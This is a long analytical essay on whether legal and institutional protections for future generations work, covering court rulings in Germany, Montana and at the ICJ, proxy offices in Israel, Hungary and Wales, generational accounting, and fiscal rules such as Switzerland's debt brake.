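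The judges treated Germany's remaining carbon emissions as a fixed total, so the more the country emits before 2030, the less it can emit afterwards. If 100 units were left and Germany used 90 by 2030, people in the 2030s would have to live on 10, and a government could achieve that only by severely restricting how they travel, heat their homes and earn a living. The court held in March 2021 that the law already threatened those later freedoms, in what Araújo and Koessler translate as an "advance interference-like effect".

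The freedoms in question belonged to the young people who brought the complaint. The court said expressly that people not yet born have no fundamental rights that anyone can assert today. Article 20a, the clause on future generations, mattered because judges could use it to interpret the rights of the living, which strengthened a claim the complainants already had.

The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set targets beyond 2030. It did not find the 2030 target unconstitutional, but within two weeks of the judgment's publication, the cabinet had agreed to tighten that target too. The amended law, which parliament passed in June 2021, required emissions cuts of 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040, and brought the deadline for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

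No other ruling about future generations has produced such a quick and concrete response. The timing helped, because a federal election was due that September and the Greens were polling well. The European Union had also raised its own 2030 target the previous December, so Germany would have had to do more anyway. The court can take most of the credit for the targets after 2030, which it ordered, but a smaller and uncertain share for the extra ten percentage points by 2030.

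Making ministers follow the law was harder. A ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly emissions limit had to produce an emergency programme within three months. Transport kept exceeding its limit, and the transport minister's programme fell well short of the cuts required. Environmental groups sued, and in November 2023 a Berlin court ordered the government to take stronger action on transport and buildings.

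Parliament changed the law instead. Since July 2024, individual sectors have had no binding yearly limits, and the government has to act only if official projections show, two years running, that the country will exceed its total allowance up to 2030. The national targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045 remain, but parliament removed the rule that could embarrass a particular minister within months, which the groups had just used successfully in court. Several of the groups and Neubauer returned to the Constitutional Court that autumn to challenge the new version.

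German emissions were about 39% below their 1990 level in 2021 and about 48% below it in 2024. Wind and solar power account for some of the fall, as do production cuts in heavy industry after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised gas prices. Nobody knows how much higher emissions would have been under the 2019 law.

### Held v. Montana

Montana's 1972 constitution requires the state and each person to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". The legislature nevertheless passed a law that banned officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines and power stations. Sixteen young people challenged the ban with the help of Our Children's Trust, a non-profit law firm. They won at trial in 2023, and in December 2024 the state's Supreme Court agreed that the constitutional right to a clean and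 healthful environment includes a stable climate.

Some of the same plaintiffs, with the same law firm, then sued over three of President Trump's executive orders promoting fossil fuels. The US Constitution contains no environmental right, so they relied on the rights to life and liberty. Truthdig's *Young Climate Plaintiffs Suing Trump Aren’t Giving Up, Despite Setback* reports that a federal judge "reluctantly" dismissed the case. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal and called the alleged harms speculative, according to KBZK's *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit*. The difference in constitutional text probably affected who won, since similar plaintiffs made similar claims in both cases. But the cases also differ in other ways, since striking down one state law is a smaller step for a judge than blocking a national energy policy.

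The win in Montana let officials consider the climate again, but didn't oblige them to refuse any permits. The Republican-controlled legislature responded in 2025 by passing three laws on environmental reviews and air quality. One treats the reviews as purely procedural, so an agency that finds serious harm to the climate cannot refuse a permit on that ground. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the laws put "blinders back on state agencies".

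Thirteen of the plaintiffs asked the state Supreme Court to take up the new laws directly. Eggert (2026) reports in *Montana Supreme Court Denies Held Plaintiffs’ Bid to Block Laws* that the court declined on 23 December 2025. The majority did not rule on whether the laws are constitutional. It saw no emergency that would justify skipping the lower courts, and noted that the plaintiffs had waited seven months after the laws took effect. A decision could take years, during which the laws remain in force. There is no sign yet that the case has reduced Montana's emissions.

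### What officials make of these rights

Most decisions about rivers and forests never reach a judge, so a constitutional right could matter a good deal if it influenced the officials who issue permits. For *Why Constitutional Environmental Rights Don't Matter*, Ziaja (2026) interviewed current and former staff of natural resource agencies in Montana and Hawaii. They generally saw the right to a healthy environment as unimportant to their work and were influenced more by budgets, staff numbers and their own values. Agencies in New York and Pennsylvania declined to take part, New York's because of pending lawsuits, so the interviews cover only two states, both with small populations.

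Hawaii was a partial exception. Officials there did pay attention to the public trust doctrine, under which the state holds water and other resources in trust for the people. The article of the state's constitution that contains this doctrine begins with "the benefit of present and future generations", whereas the separate right to a healthful environment does not mention them. Ziaja attributes the officials' attention to their compulsory training in the public trust and to the connection people in Hawaii make between it and Native Hawaiian rights. The mention of future generations may therefore not have made the difference, and training seems to help a legal duty reach the staff who handle permits.

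Hawaii also reached a rare settlement in 2024 in *Navahine F. v. Hawai‘i*, a suit by young people over transport emissions, and committed itself to a series of measures to cut them. *Breakthrough Climate Constitutionalism?* treats this settlement and *Held* as possible turning points after decades in which only a few narrow cases had succeeded. The settlement has one practical advantage over the Montana judgment in *Held*, because the government that must carry it out agreed to it.

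### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice answered a question from the UN General Assembly about states' duties on climate change, including what states that damage the climate owe to people of "present and future generations". Law students in the Pacific had proposed the question, and Vanuatu led the campaign for it.

The judges were unanimous and, in places, surprisingly firm. States must take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and their national plans under the Paris Agreement must be as ambitious as they can manage. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation. But the Court derived all this from treaties and long-standing customary law, such as the duty not to damage other countries' environments.

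Intergenerational equity, the principle of fairness between generations, had a smaller role. The Court treated it as one form of the general idea of equity, which guides how existing duties are interpreted, and not as a separate obligation that anyone could enforce on behalf of the unborn. The German judges used Article 20a in much the same way, and in both courts concern for future generations strengthened a duty that had a different basis.

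Compensation is even harder to get, because a claimant has to show damage and connect it to what a particular state did, and damage expected in 2126 hasn't happened yet. Only states can bring disputes before the Court, usually with the other side's consent, and its advisory opinions aren't binding.

National judges could still give it force. ESCR-Net points out that the Colombian court similarly treated the country's promises under the Paris Agreement as enforceable at home in 2018. A court that followed this example would face the same difficulty as the one in Bogotá, where the ministries missed their deadlines within months.

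## Public offices for future generations: do they survive using their powers?

A court acts only when somebody sues, but a government can create a proxy representative, a public office or body that routinely presents the interests of future generations to ministers or parliament. Such an office could be the living enforcer that sceptics say is missing, if it has real powers and is allowed to keep them.

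### Twenty-five bodies

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for bodies that represent future generations. He counted only those with people in post, regular access to government or parliament, and a remit wider than a single policy area. He found 25 such bodies, almost all national, in 17 countries, and 16 still existed when he wrote. The first four date from 1993, the year after the Rio summit on sustainable development.

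Rose sorts these offices into three types by who sits on them. Independent guardians are experts, often called commissioners, whom ministers usually have no authority to direct. Political or administrative bodies consist of serving politicians or officials, like the Committee for the Future in Finland's parliament. Stakeholder councils bring together unions, employers, environmental groups and academics.

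| | Founded | Still existing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent guardians | 9 | 4 |
| Political or administrative bodies | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder councils | 10 | 8 |

Nearly all of these bodies can publicise an issue, give advice and make recommendations. Only four of the 25 had what Rose calls "hard power", meaning a tool that prevents a minister from ignoring them. Examples include a right to go to court, a power to suspend a decision, or a rule that the government must answer recommendations in writing and justify any departure from them. Even hard power may have little effect. Belgium's government must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation from its sustainable development council, but it can still reject it.

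Rose measured the bodies' formal powers, so his scores don't measure how much influence they had. A commissioner who never uses a veto scores as high as one who uses it often. To find out what happens when an office uses its powers, we have to look at individual cases.

### Israel: a power to delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge and former legal adviser to a Knesset committee, held the post for five years. According to Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, he had up to four staff and a budget of about €400,000 a year. His remit covered almost everything except foreign and security policy.

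Shoham's strongest power was that he could in effect delay a bill, though he could not defeat it. Under the law, translated in the Knesset's brochure on the office, *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), the Knesset's staff had to send him every bill, and he could declare any of them particularly relevant to future generations. The chair of the committee handling the bill then had to invite him to the debate and give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion. Since Shoham could decide how much time he needed, this power was a serious threat to any bill with a deadline, such as the state budget.

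Shoham seldom used his power to delay bills. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes his explanation that a commissioner who does so "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". A simple majority could abolish his office at any time, so he preferred to hint at delay in private. Rose and Hoffmann report that one such hint sped up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. This is the clearest case of the power affecting a decision, but the law benefited children who were already alive and had parents who could vote.

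Rose and Hoffmann report that Shoham's office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded, but they do not say who counted them or what qualified as a success. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, a bachelor's thesis by Kopča (2024), gives the same figures and credits them to a 2021 work by Levi. The thesis adds that the average Knesset member submitted about ten bills over the same period, of which two or three passed. On these numbers, the commissioner's success rate was 56%, compared with 20–30% for the average member.

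The comparison overstates his success. Rose and Hoffmann's total includes amendments to existing laws, which are often easier to pass than whole bills. The 2001 law lists the commissioner's functions as giving opinions, advice and reports, not introducing bills, so elected members presumably had to sponsor his proposals, and he could concentrate on those that already had a willing sponsor. Rose and Hoffmann also list an air pollution law among his successes, but the Knesset passed Israel's Clean Air Law in 2008, two years after he left, and environmental groups had campaigned hard for it. Some of the 93 would surely have passed without him, but nobody seems to have worked out how many.

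When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Speaker of the Knesset did not appoint a successor, although the law required one. By that October, a bill to abolish the post was already on a committee's agenda (Knesset House Committee, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2006). Kopča dates the abolition to 2007, but members were still debating another abolition bill on 23 November 2010 (Knesset House Committee, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2010), so Rose and Hoffmann's date of 2010 must be right.

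Those minutes show what some members disliked about the office. Moshe Gafni, who sponsored the bill, complained that elected members already had to worry about legal advisers, the state comptroller and the Supreme Court, and that a commissioner was one more constraint. He pointed out that the Knesset had been breaking its own law for years by leaving the post empty, and concluded that it should repeal the law. Rachel Adatto thought members had become so much more aware of the environment since 2001 that they no longer needed anyone to make them think ahead. Dov Khenin disagreed. He said modern politics systematically favours the short term, and proposed a smaller office with a clearer role. Shoham told the committee that he would not mind losing the power to delay bills.

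Naama Teschner, a researcher at the Knesset, later gave two reasons for the abolition, both quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development. Members objected to the cost, and they felt that the commissioner had too much authority to interfere in their work. The cost can hardly have mattered much to a national budget. The second complaint fits the sceptics' prediction that a body with real power over ministers and legislators will lose it, although Shoham had barely used his power and apparently lost it simply because he had it.

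### Hungary: a power to suspend

Hungary's parliament gave its Ombudsman for Future Generations a narrower subject and stronger tools. The group Protect the Future had campaigned for the office for years, and two earlier bills had failed. In 2007 parliament passed a third almost unanimously, after a compromise that limited the ombudsman mainly to the environment. It elected Sándor Fülöp to the post in May 2008. Rose and Hoffmann report that he had 35 staff, most of them lawyers, and a budget of just under €1 million.

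Any citizen could bring Fülöp a complaint about the environment. He could then demand documents, including confidential ones, and enter a site where irreversible damage was imminent. If he recommended a remedy, the authority or company concerned had to reply within 30 days. He could also suspend administrative measures that harmed the environment, pending a review of their legality, and ask the Constitutional Court to examine a law.

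In its first 18 months his office handled 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and took part in 81 consultations on draft laws. These figures measure procedural activity. Rose and Hoffmann also report that the ombudsman stopped a change to a Budapest district's development plan that would have put more land under concrete, got a factory to follow noise rules, and helped to secure state money for agricultural gene collections. Sarakbi (2021), in *Governing for the Future*, adds that he helped to prevent the privatisation of state forests and public water utilities.

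The noise rules mainly benefited people living next to the factory. The gene collections are a better test, because their main value is to farmers who may need a hardy strain of wheat decades from now. None of these accounts compares the places where Fülöp intervened with similar places where he did not, so some of the plans might have collapsed anyway. But he could suspend a measure or take it to court. When an authority backs down after an official with those powers objects, the objection is more likely to be the reason than when the official can only give advice.

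In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. Its 2011 reforms turned the ombudsman into a deputy of a general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The deputy formally has much the same responsibilities as the ombudsman had, but can exercise them only with the commissioner's agreement. Fülöp, who had also come into conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government, resigned in September 2012. Rose found that the ombudsman and the deputy who replaced him were the only proxy representatives anywhere with a basis in a constitution. That constitutional basis kept the post in existence but did not protect its independence.

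The reforms that ended Fülöp's separate office also abolished Hungary's commissioners for data protection and for minorities, who looked after people already alive. The government was evidently weakening independent watchdogs in general, though Fülöp's office may have annoyed it more than most through its work on the forests and the water companies. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken European law by ending the data protection commissioner's term early. Fülöp had no comparable protection, because European law doesn't require a country to have an ombudsman for future generations.

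### Wales: duties for every public body

The Welsh system relies less on one powerful official and more on duties for the whole public sector. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 applies to councils, health boards, national parks and the Welsh government. Sarakbi counted 44 such bodies in 2021, and Rose and Hoffmann now count 56.

Each body must publish "well-being objectives" and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It must design them to contribute as much as possible to seven national goals: a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language. The Act also prescribes five ways of working. A body should balance short-term needs against long-term ones, try to prevent problems, consider how its objectives affect other goals and other bodies, collaborate, and involve the people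 concerned.

A health board that takes this seriously might move money from treating diabetes to preventing it. But most of the goals would suit a programme for people alive today, and they can conflict. Supporters of a new road can appeal to prosperity and opponents to resilience, and the Act does not rank one above the other.

The Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress. The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body under section 20 of the Act. The body has to supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but does not have to follow them. Sophie Howe, who held the post from 2016 to 2023, carried out the only two reviews so far. Her successor, Derek Walker, told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that he has "the weakest type of Commissioner role" in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can set legal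 standards and enforce them.

The office is also small. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion (*Fit for the Future?*, 2026). Section 20 reviews cost extra, and a change in accounting rules has stopped Walker from saving for them. The Welsh government controls his budget, even though it is one of the bodies he monitors. The deputy commissioner told Kopča that the office took a 5% budget cut in April 2024 and lost a fifth of its staff.

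The commissioner's office claims considerable influence in its own reports. By its count, cited by Kopča, the Welsh government had carried out 59% of the recommendations in Howe's main 2020 report, including 93% of those on cutting carbon and 24% of those on childhood trauma. The government had its own reasons for cutting carbon, including legal targets, so the gap may mainly reflect which recommendations matched existing plans. The same selection effect makes compliance with treaties hard to interpret.

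### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Act most often cite a decision about the M4 motorway, which narrows as it passes Newport in south-east Wales and is regularly congested there. For years the Welsh government planned a 14-mile relief road south of the city, across the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Howe objected to the plan on behalf of future generations. After a public inquiry lasting more than a year, an inspector recommended building the road, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019.

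This is the kind of decision that a future-generation norm ought to produce. Much of the benefit of an intact wetland and lower emissions will go to people who, unlike the drivers stuck in traffic, could not vote in 2021. Ministers had also already spent more than £100 million preparing the scheme.

Several other things explain the refusal at least as well. The road would have cost about £1.4 billion, a large share of a small government's investment budget, and Brexit had made future budgets uncertain. Drakeford said he would have refused because of the cost alone. The Labour Party was divided over the scheme, and he had replaced a First Minister who favoured it. The Welsh government had declared a climate emergency about five weeks earlier. Older laws protecting wildlife sites also applied to the Levels.

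Drakeford added that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. That makes it harder to attribute the whole decision to cost, but the extra weight could have come from the Act, the older conservation laws or his own convictions. The Act was already in force when the previous First Minister's government argued at the inquiry for building the road, and its lawyers maintained that the scheme complied with the Act. Since the Act was compatible with both building the road and refusing it, it can't have dictated either decision.

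It may still have contributed. Howe was a public official with a statutory duty to speak about the long term, so her objection was harder to dismiss than a campaign group's. The Act also gave opponents a set of official goals to quote. If it influenced ministers in this way, we would expect similar decisions in less famous cases, and there is some sign of that. In 2023 the Welsh government dropped or sent back most of the road schemes it had put under review, partly for environmental reasons. But by then it also had stricter climate targets, so these decisions do not establish what caused the earlier one.

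### What the auditor and the Senedd found

The Act requires the Auditor General for Wales to examine how public bodies apply it. In April 2025 the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, reported that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term plans and affecting some daily decisions. He also found that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought and said that the health service still had work to do. He concluded that "the Act is not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

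Crompton's evidence is mostly about procedure, because the law restricts what he can examine. He and his officials told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that they may look at whether bodies follow the Act's principles when they set objectives and take steps to meet them. In practice, this means looking mainly at how bodies set the objectives, and they would like to look more widely. Crompton has not assessed whether the Act is good value for money, and thinks doing so would be difficult, if not impossible.

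The committee took evidence from May to December 2025 and published its report in March 2026, calling progress mixed. Public bodies were meeting their duties to plan and report, but several witnesses doubted that this achieved much. The Vale of Glamorgan's council said that preparing an assessment and a plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle. Peter Davies, a former sustainable development commissioner, described a form of decoupling in which bodies comply with the Act through a separate process but do not use it to plan their actual work. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, described another form, "future-generations washing", in which bodies adopt the Act's vocabulary but carry on in ways that undermine it.

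The committee also heard from nearly 350 members of the public. Few knew of the Act, though most liked the idea once somebody explained it. They often described official consultations as tokenistic. Walker told the committee that "we are not on track to achieve our seven well-being goals". Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said her government was proud of the Act but not content with the outcomes.

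Several witnesses, including Howe and the Institute of Welsh Affairs, said it is hard to show that the Act caused a particular decision. Wales has only one government, and it has applied the Act to itself from the beginning. The pandemic, Brexit and the rise in living costs all happened during the same ten years. Comparing Wales with England would help a little, but the two were already governed by different parties with different priorities.

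Ministers have brought new public bodies under the Act in stages, which allows a better comparison. A researcher could measure how spending on prevention, for example, changed after the later bodies were added, and compare this with the change in bodies that had been covered all along. The comparison would be imperfect, because ministers chose which bodies to add and some of these may have begun to prepare early. But it would come closer to showing what would have happened without the Act than the interviews and case studies that make up most of the evidence so far. A research fellow in the Welsh government has already sketched a possible evaluation, which could include a comparison of this kind.

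Witnesses disagreed most about enforcement. Environmental groups pointed out that nobody has yet used the Act to overturn a public body's decision, and a food charity described failed attempts to use it against planning permission for fast-food outlets. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar, thought that some of the Act's procedural duties could support a court case. Others, including several health and council officials, feared that penalties would make public bodies defensive. The deputy commissioner had similarly told Kopča that officials speak more honestly to somebody who cannot punish them. Howe recalled occasions when threatening a section 20 review had been enough to get action.

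The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court and having the Senedd, rather than ministers, appoint and fund the office. It also asked for a rapid review of the whole Act, with draft findings by June 2027. Hutt's government had said that it deliberately left enforceable rights out of the Act and saw no need for further change on enforcement. It had accepted the Auditor General's call for an evaluation only "in principle", because it could not bind its successor, and had rejected his proposals for encouraging more spending on prevention. That left the main questions to the government formed after the May 2026 election. Its decisions on the commissioner's funding and power to sue will be better evidence of its commitment than another statement of support for the Act.

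### Do strong offices fall and weak ones last?

The three histories suggest that offices with weaker powers last longer. Israel's commissioner and Hungary's ombudsman had the strongest formal powers of the bodies Rose studied, and both offices lost them within a decade. Wales still has its commissioner, who can compel very little. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has 17 members of parliament and hardly any legal power, has lasted since 1993. Sarakbi describes a trade-off between impact and longevity, in which an office survives most easily by having little influence.

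Rose's full list does not support this very well, because all four bodies with the fewest formal powers have also gone. France's council for future generations lasted three years. The British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission in 2011, although the commission could only advise and usually did so politely. Weak bodies may be easy to close because few people would miss them. Most of the survivors on Rose's list have moderate powers, which make them useful without making them rivals to the government.

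Even that is uncertain with 25 bodies. Nine of them have gone, so if power had nothing to do with survival, the chance that the two strongest would both be among the nine is

(9/25) × (8/24) = 0.12

or about one in eight. Independent guardians have a worse record than the other types, with four survivors out of nine. But if type made no difference to survival, they would still do that badly about one time in seven. Two of the lost guardians also had successors, in Hungary and in Wales. The Welsh one was a stopgap that gave way to a stronger office, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

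The three main cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the offices' powers. Israel's office began as the project of one member of a small party, and a simple majority could abolish it. Hungary's government abolished its office while rewriting the entire constitution. In Wales, Labour led every government from 1999 until the 2026 election, so the office spent its first ten years under the party that had created it. It might have fared worse under opponents, whatever its powers. Finland's committee works in a country whose civil service already plans far ahead, and it is made up of members of the parliament it advises, so other members have less reason to see its advice as outside interference.

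The cases are also not independent. Shoham told the Knesset that Hungary had set up its office on the basis of Israel's experience. Witnesses in Wales cited Israel as a warning against giving a commissioner too much power. If governments design weak offices because they have heard what happened to a strong one, those offices survive partly because governments wanted them to last.

Nobody appears to have compared offices for future generations with watchdogs for living people, such as children's commissioners, although the sceptics' prediction can't be tested without that comparison. In Hungary, where the comparison is easiest, the government took away the independence of both kinds of office in a single reform.

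## Public finance: published estimates and binding rules

Hungary's government weakened its ombudsman for future generations with a single reform, but a calculation is harder to get rid of because any economist can redo it. In the early 1990s, three American economists proposed that the government publish the bill it was leaving to later taxpayers, so that politicians would have to face it. Others trust only a legal limit on borrowing. The two approaches are easier to compare in public finance than in most fields because governments record what they raise, spend and owe every year.

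### The bill left to the unborn

The deficit, the usual measure of government borrowing, is a poor guide to what later taxpayers will owe. Auerbach, Gokhale and Kotlikoff (1991), in *Generational Accounts*, point out that the deficit's size depends on how officials label each payment. The US government records workers' contributions to Social Security, the state pension scheme, as taxes and their pensions as transfers. It could instead call the contributions loans and the pensions repayments. Everyone would pay and receive the same amounts, but the reported deficit would be very different.

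Auerbach and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't depend on labels. A generational account is the present value of the taxes that an age group will pay over its remaining life, minus the transfers it will receive. Present value means what a future sum is worth today. At 5% interest, for example, 105 dollars due next year has a present value of 100. Since somebody has to pay for everything the government ever buys, the accounts must satisfy a budget constraint:

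accounts of the living + accounts of the unborn + government net wealth = present value of all future government purchases

In symbols, if the current year is t,

[N(t) + N(t−1) + … + N(t−D)] + [N(t+1) + N(t+2) + …] + W = G(t) + G(t+1)/(1+r) + G(t+2)/(1+r)² + …

Here N(k) is the account of everyone born in year k, D is the maximum age, and W is the government's wealth minus its debts. G(s) is what the government buys in year s, and r is the discount rate, the interest rate used to convert future sums into present values. Economists estimate everything except the second bracket, and the amount needed to balance the equation is the burden on the unborn.

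Suppose a government owes 20 billion. This year it buys goods and services for 100 billion and taxes people now alive by the same amount. In thirty years it will buy another 100 billion and pay these people 40 billion in pensions, and by then all the taxpayers will be people who are not yet born. Their burden is

20 + (100 + 40)/(1 + r)³⁰

which comes to about 78 billion at a discount rate of 3% and 44 billion at 6%. A higher rate therefore seems to lighten the burden. But the unborn will pay in thirty years, after the old debt has grown with interest, and the sum they will actually have to find is 189 billion at 3% and 255 billion at 6%. If they earn 500 billion between them, the government will take 38% of their income in the first case and 51% in the second. An economist can thus make a higher discount rate look good or bad for the unborn by choosing which of these figures to report.

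For the United States in 1989, Auerbach and colleagues used a discount rate of 6% and estimated the present value of future government purchases at $25.4 trillion. People then alive would pay $21.2 trillion of this. The government's debts exceeded its assets by $0.5 trillion, which left $4.7 trillion for later generations to pay. With this amount spread over all of them, a boy born in 1990 would pay an average of $89,500 over his lifetime, compared with $73,700 for a boy born in 1989. After allowing for economic growth, the difference was 20.5%. It rose to 42.7% if spending on Medicare, the health insurance scheme for the elderly, grew two percentage points a year faster than the economy for twenty years.

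### Three years in the US budget

The White House budget office soon published an experimental chapter of generational accounts. The chapter ran for three years under Presidents Bush and Clinton, starting with the budget for 1993, and was then dropped. *Generational Accounting* (1998), a staff paper from the President's Commission to Study Capital Budgeting, explains that the office found ordinary year-by-year projections more illuminating.

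The chairman of a Senate subcommittee meanwhile asked the Congressional Budget Office to assess the method. Sturrock, who wrote the assessment, *Who Pays and When?* (1995), agreed that the government could not keep its tax and spending policies forever. But the office decided against adding the accounts to its regular budget outlook because it considered them analysis and not accounting.

The discount rate was the most serious technical problem. Sturrock calculated each generation's lifetime net tax rate, meaning its taxes minus transfers as a share of what it earns from work:

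| Discount rate | Newborns | Future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 49% |
| 6% | 37% | 78% |
| 9% | 43% | 126% |

The three rates roughly match past returns on government bonds, shares and private capital. Nobody can look up the correct rate, because people don't trade their future taxes and pensions in a market. At 9%, future generations would owe more than they earn, which is impossible. The choice of rate seemed to matter little in the 1991 paper, where the gap between newborns and the unborn was 20.5% at a rate of 6% and 21.6% at 3%. In Sturrock's figures, it ranges from 88% to 193%.

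Auerbach and colleagues also assumed that government borrowing would not affect future incomes. But when a government borrows less, more money is left for private investment, which raises later incomes. Sturrock thought that because the accounts ignore this, they might overstate a deficit cut's effect on newborns by about 25% and understate its effect on distant generations by about 65%. The accounts also cover who pays for government purchases but not who benefits from them, so a dam that supplies water for a century appears only as a cost.

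The highest estimates are based on the assumption that nobody now alive will ever pay more tax. By 1998, according to the President's Commission to Study Capital Budgeting, the latest estimates of the lifetime tax rate were 29% for newborns and 49% for future generations. But if everyone alive shared the increase, a 9% rise in all taxes would close the gap, and both groups would pay 32%. The estimate for future generations had been 82% in early 1994, and a figure that can change this much in four years is a weak basis for asking voters to accept a tax rise.

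It is hard to find a budget decision that the generational accounts changed. Auerbach and colleagues estimated that the large deficit-cutting deal Congress passed in 1990 would save each future male $39,700 if it became permanent, but their paper did not come out until the following March. Another deal followed in 1993, while the experimental chapter was still appearing, but politicians argued about the ordinary deficit and interest rates.

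By Sturrock's account, Congress shifted the most costs onto later generations between the 1950s and the 1970s, when deficits were low, by raising pensions and health benefits for the elderly. In the 1980s deficits were high, but a 1983 law that trimmed future pensions and raised payroll taxes roughly cancelled the deficits' effect on the unborn. He doubted that generational accounts would have stopped the earlier benefit increases. Officials at the time expected productivity to grow faster and medical costs to grow more slowly than they did, and they would have put the same errors into the accounts.

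### Australia's intergenerational reports

Australia's Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998 requires the government to publish an intergenerational report at least every five years, assessing whether its policies are sustainable over the next 40 years. The six reports published between 2002 and 2023 project the population, the economy and the cost of health care and pensions, but do not calculate an account for each generation. The Act doesn't require the government to do anything about the results.

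The first report is the most likely to have influenced a decision. In May 2002 the treasurer, Peter Costello, published it alongside a budget that proposed charging patients more for subsidised medicines, which the report had identified as a fast-growing cost. The Senate blocked the increase for two years and passed it in 2004. But Costello was responsible for both the report and the budget, and he may have used the projections to justify a saving he already wanted.

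In 2009 Australia's Labor government decided to raise the pension age gradually from 65 to 67. Two intergenerational reports had already made the cost of ageing a familiar subject, which may have softened opposition. But the United States had legislated the same increase in 1983 and Germany in 2007, both without a series of reports like Australia's. A later Australian government proposed a pension age of 70, but could not get the change through parliament and eventually dropped it.

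That government also damaged the reports' reputation for neutrality. Its 2015 edition compared the budget under the previous government's policies with the budget under its own, including measures that the Senate was refusing to pass. Karl Kruszelnicki, a popular science broadcaster who had appeared in advertisements for the report, publicly regretted doing so and called the report political. Unlike the United States, Australia has kept its procedure going for more than twenty years, but there is little evidence that it has changed decisions.

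### Do legal limits on borrowing work?

Some constitutions mention future generations in clauses on public money. Bhutan's requires the government to ensure that servicing its debt "will not place an undue burden on future generations", and Kenya's says that present and future generations must share the burdens and benefits of public borrowing equitably. Neither clause contains a number. Averchenkova and colleagues contrast them with fiscal rules, which are standing legal limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Poland's constitution, for example, bans public debt above three-fifths of GDP. The Polish rule does not mention future generations, but it is much easier to tell whether a government has broken it.

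Governments with fiscal rules tend to borrow less, but this may be a selection effect, since thrifty voters might demand both a rule and small deficits. Selection can also hide a rule's effect, because many governments adopt one during a debt crisis, when their deficits are unusually large.

Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, combined 30 studies in a meta-regression, which treats each result as one observation to show which kinds of study find stronger effects. Taken at face value, the studies indicate that rules restrain governments, but the evidence was weaker in those that dealt explicitly with selection. In the 2016 version of the paper, they also report that significant effects were more common in journal articles than in working papers, which suggests that some studies that found no effect were never published. Once they allowed for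 both problems, the remaining effect was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

That doesn't mean the effect is zero, and an average over many different rules can hide a few that work. Pfeil and Feld (2016), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, conclude from earlier research that strict, technical rules work better than rules that leave the judgement to politicians. Most of the studies they review compare American states or Swiss cantons. One of them found that American states tend to avoid carrying a deficit into the next year even where no law forbids it, so part of what looks like legal obedience may be custom.

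Research on older constitutions is more favourable. *Balanced budget rules and fiscal outcomes* uses data going back to the nineteenth century and finds that constitutional balanced-budget rules lowered government debt by about 11% of GDP on average. To deal with selection, it uses the legal difficulty of amending a country's constitution as an instrument. This instrument is questionable because countries with many obstacles to amendment may also have many people who can block new spending. The study also finds that enforcement may depend on the quality of democratic institutions.

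### Switzerland's debt brake

Swiss federal debt rose from 13% of GDP in 1991 to 25% in 1997. One cause was that raising tax rates required a change to the constitution, while a simple majority in parliament could increase spending. In December 2001 about 85% of voters approved a "debt brake", which limits what the federal government may spend each year:

E = k × R, where k = trend GDP / expected GDP

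The spending ceiling, E, is the revenue the government expects, R, multiplied by k, which is trend output divided by expected output. If the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs and output 2% below trend, k is 100/98 and the ceiling is 81.6 billion. With the same expected revenue in a boom that takes output 2% above trend, the ceiling falls to 78.4 billion and the government has to run a surplus. Officials record any overspending in a special account. If the total exceeds 6% of a year's spending, the government has three years to bring it back below that level.

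Officials set the brake's first ceiling too low because of how they estimated the trend. The 2003 budget went into deficit anyway, and the government introduced a transition period. Debt kept rising until 2005.

Two groups of economists have used the synthetic control method to study Switzerland's debt brake. Pfeil and Feld found that it improved the budget balance by about 3.6 percentage points on average over five years. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, found that it lowered the debt-to-GDP ratio by 2.5 percentage points on average up to 2010. They found no sign that the federal government had achieved this by shifting debt to the cantons or cutting investment.

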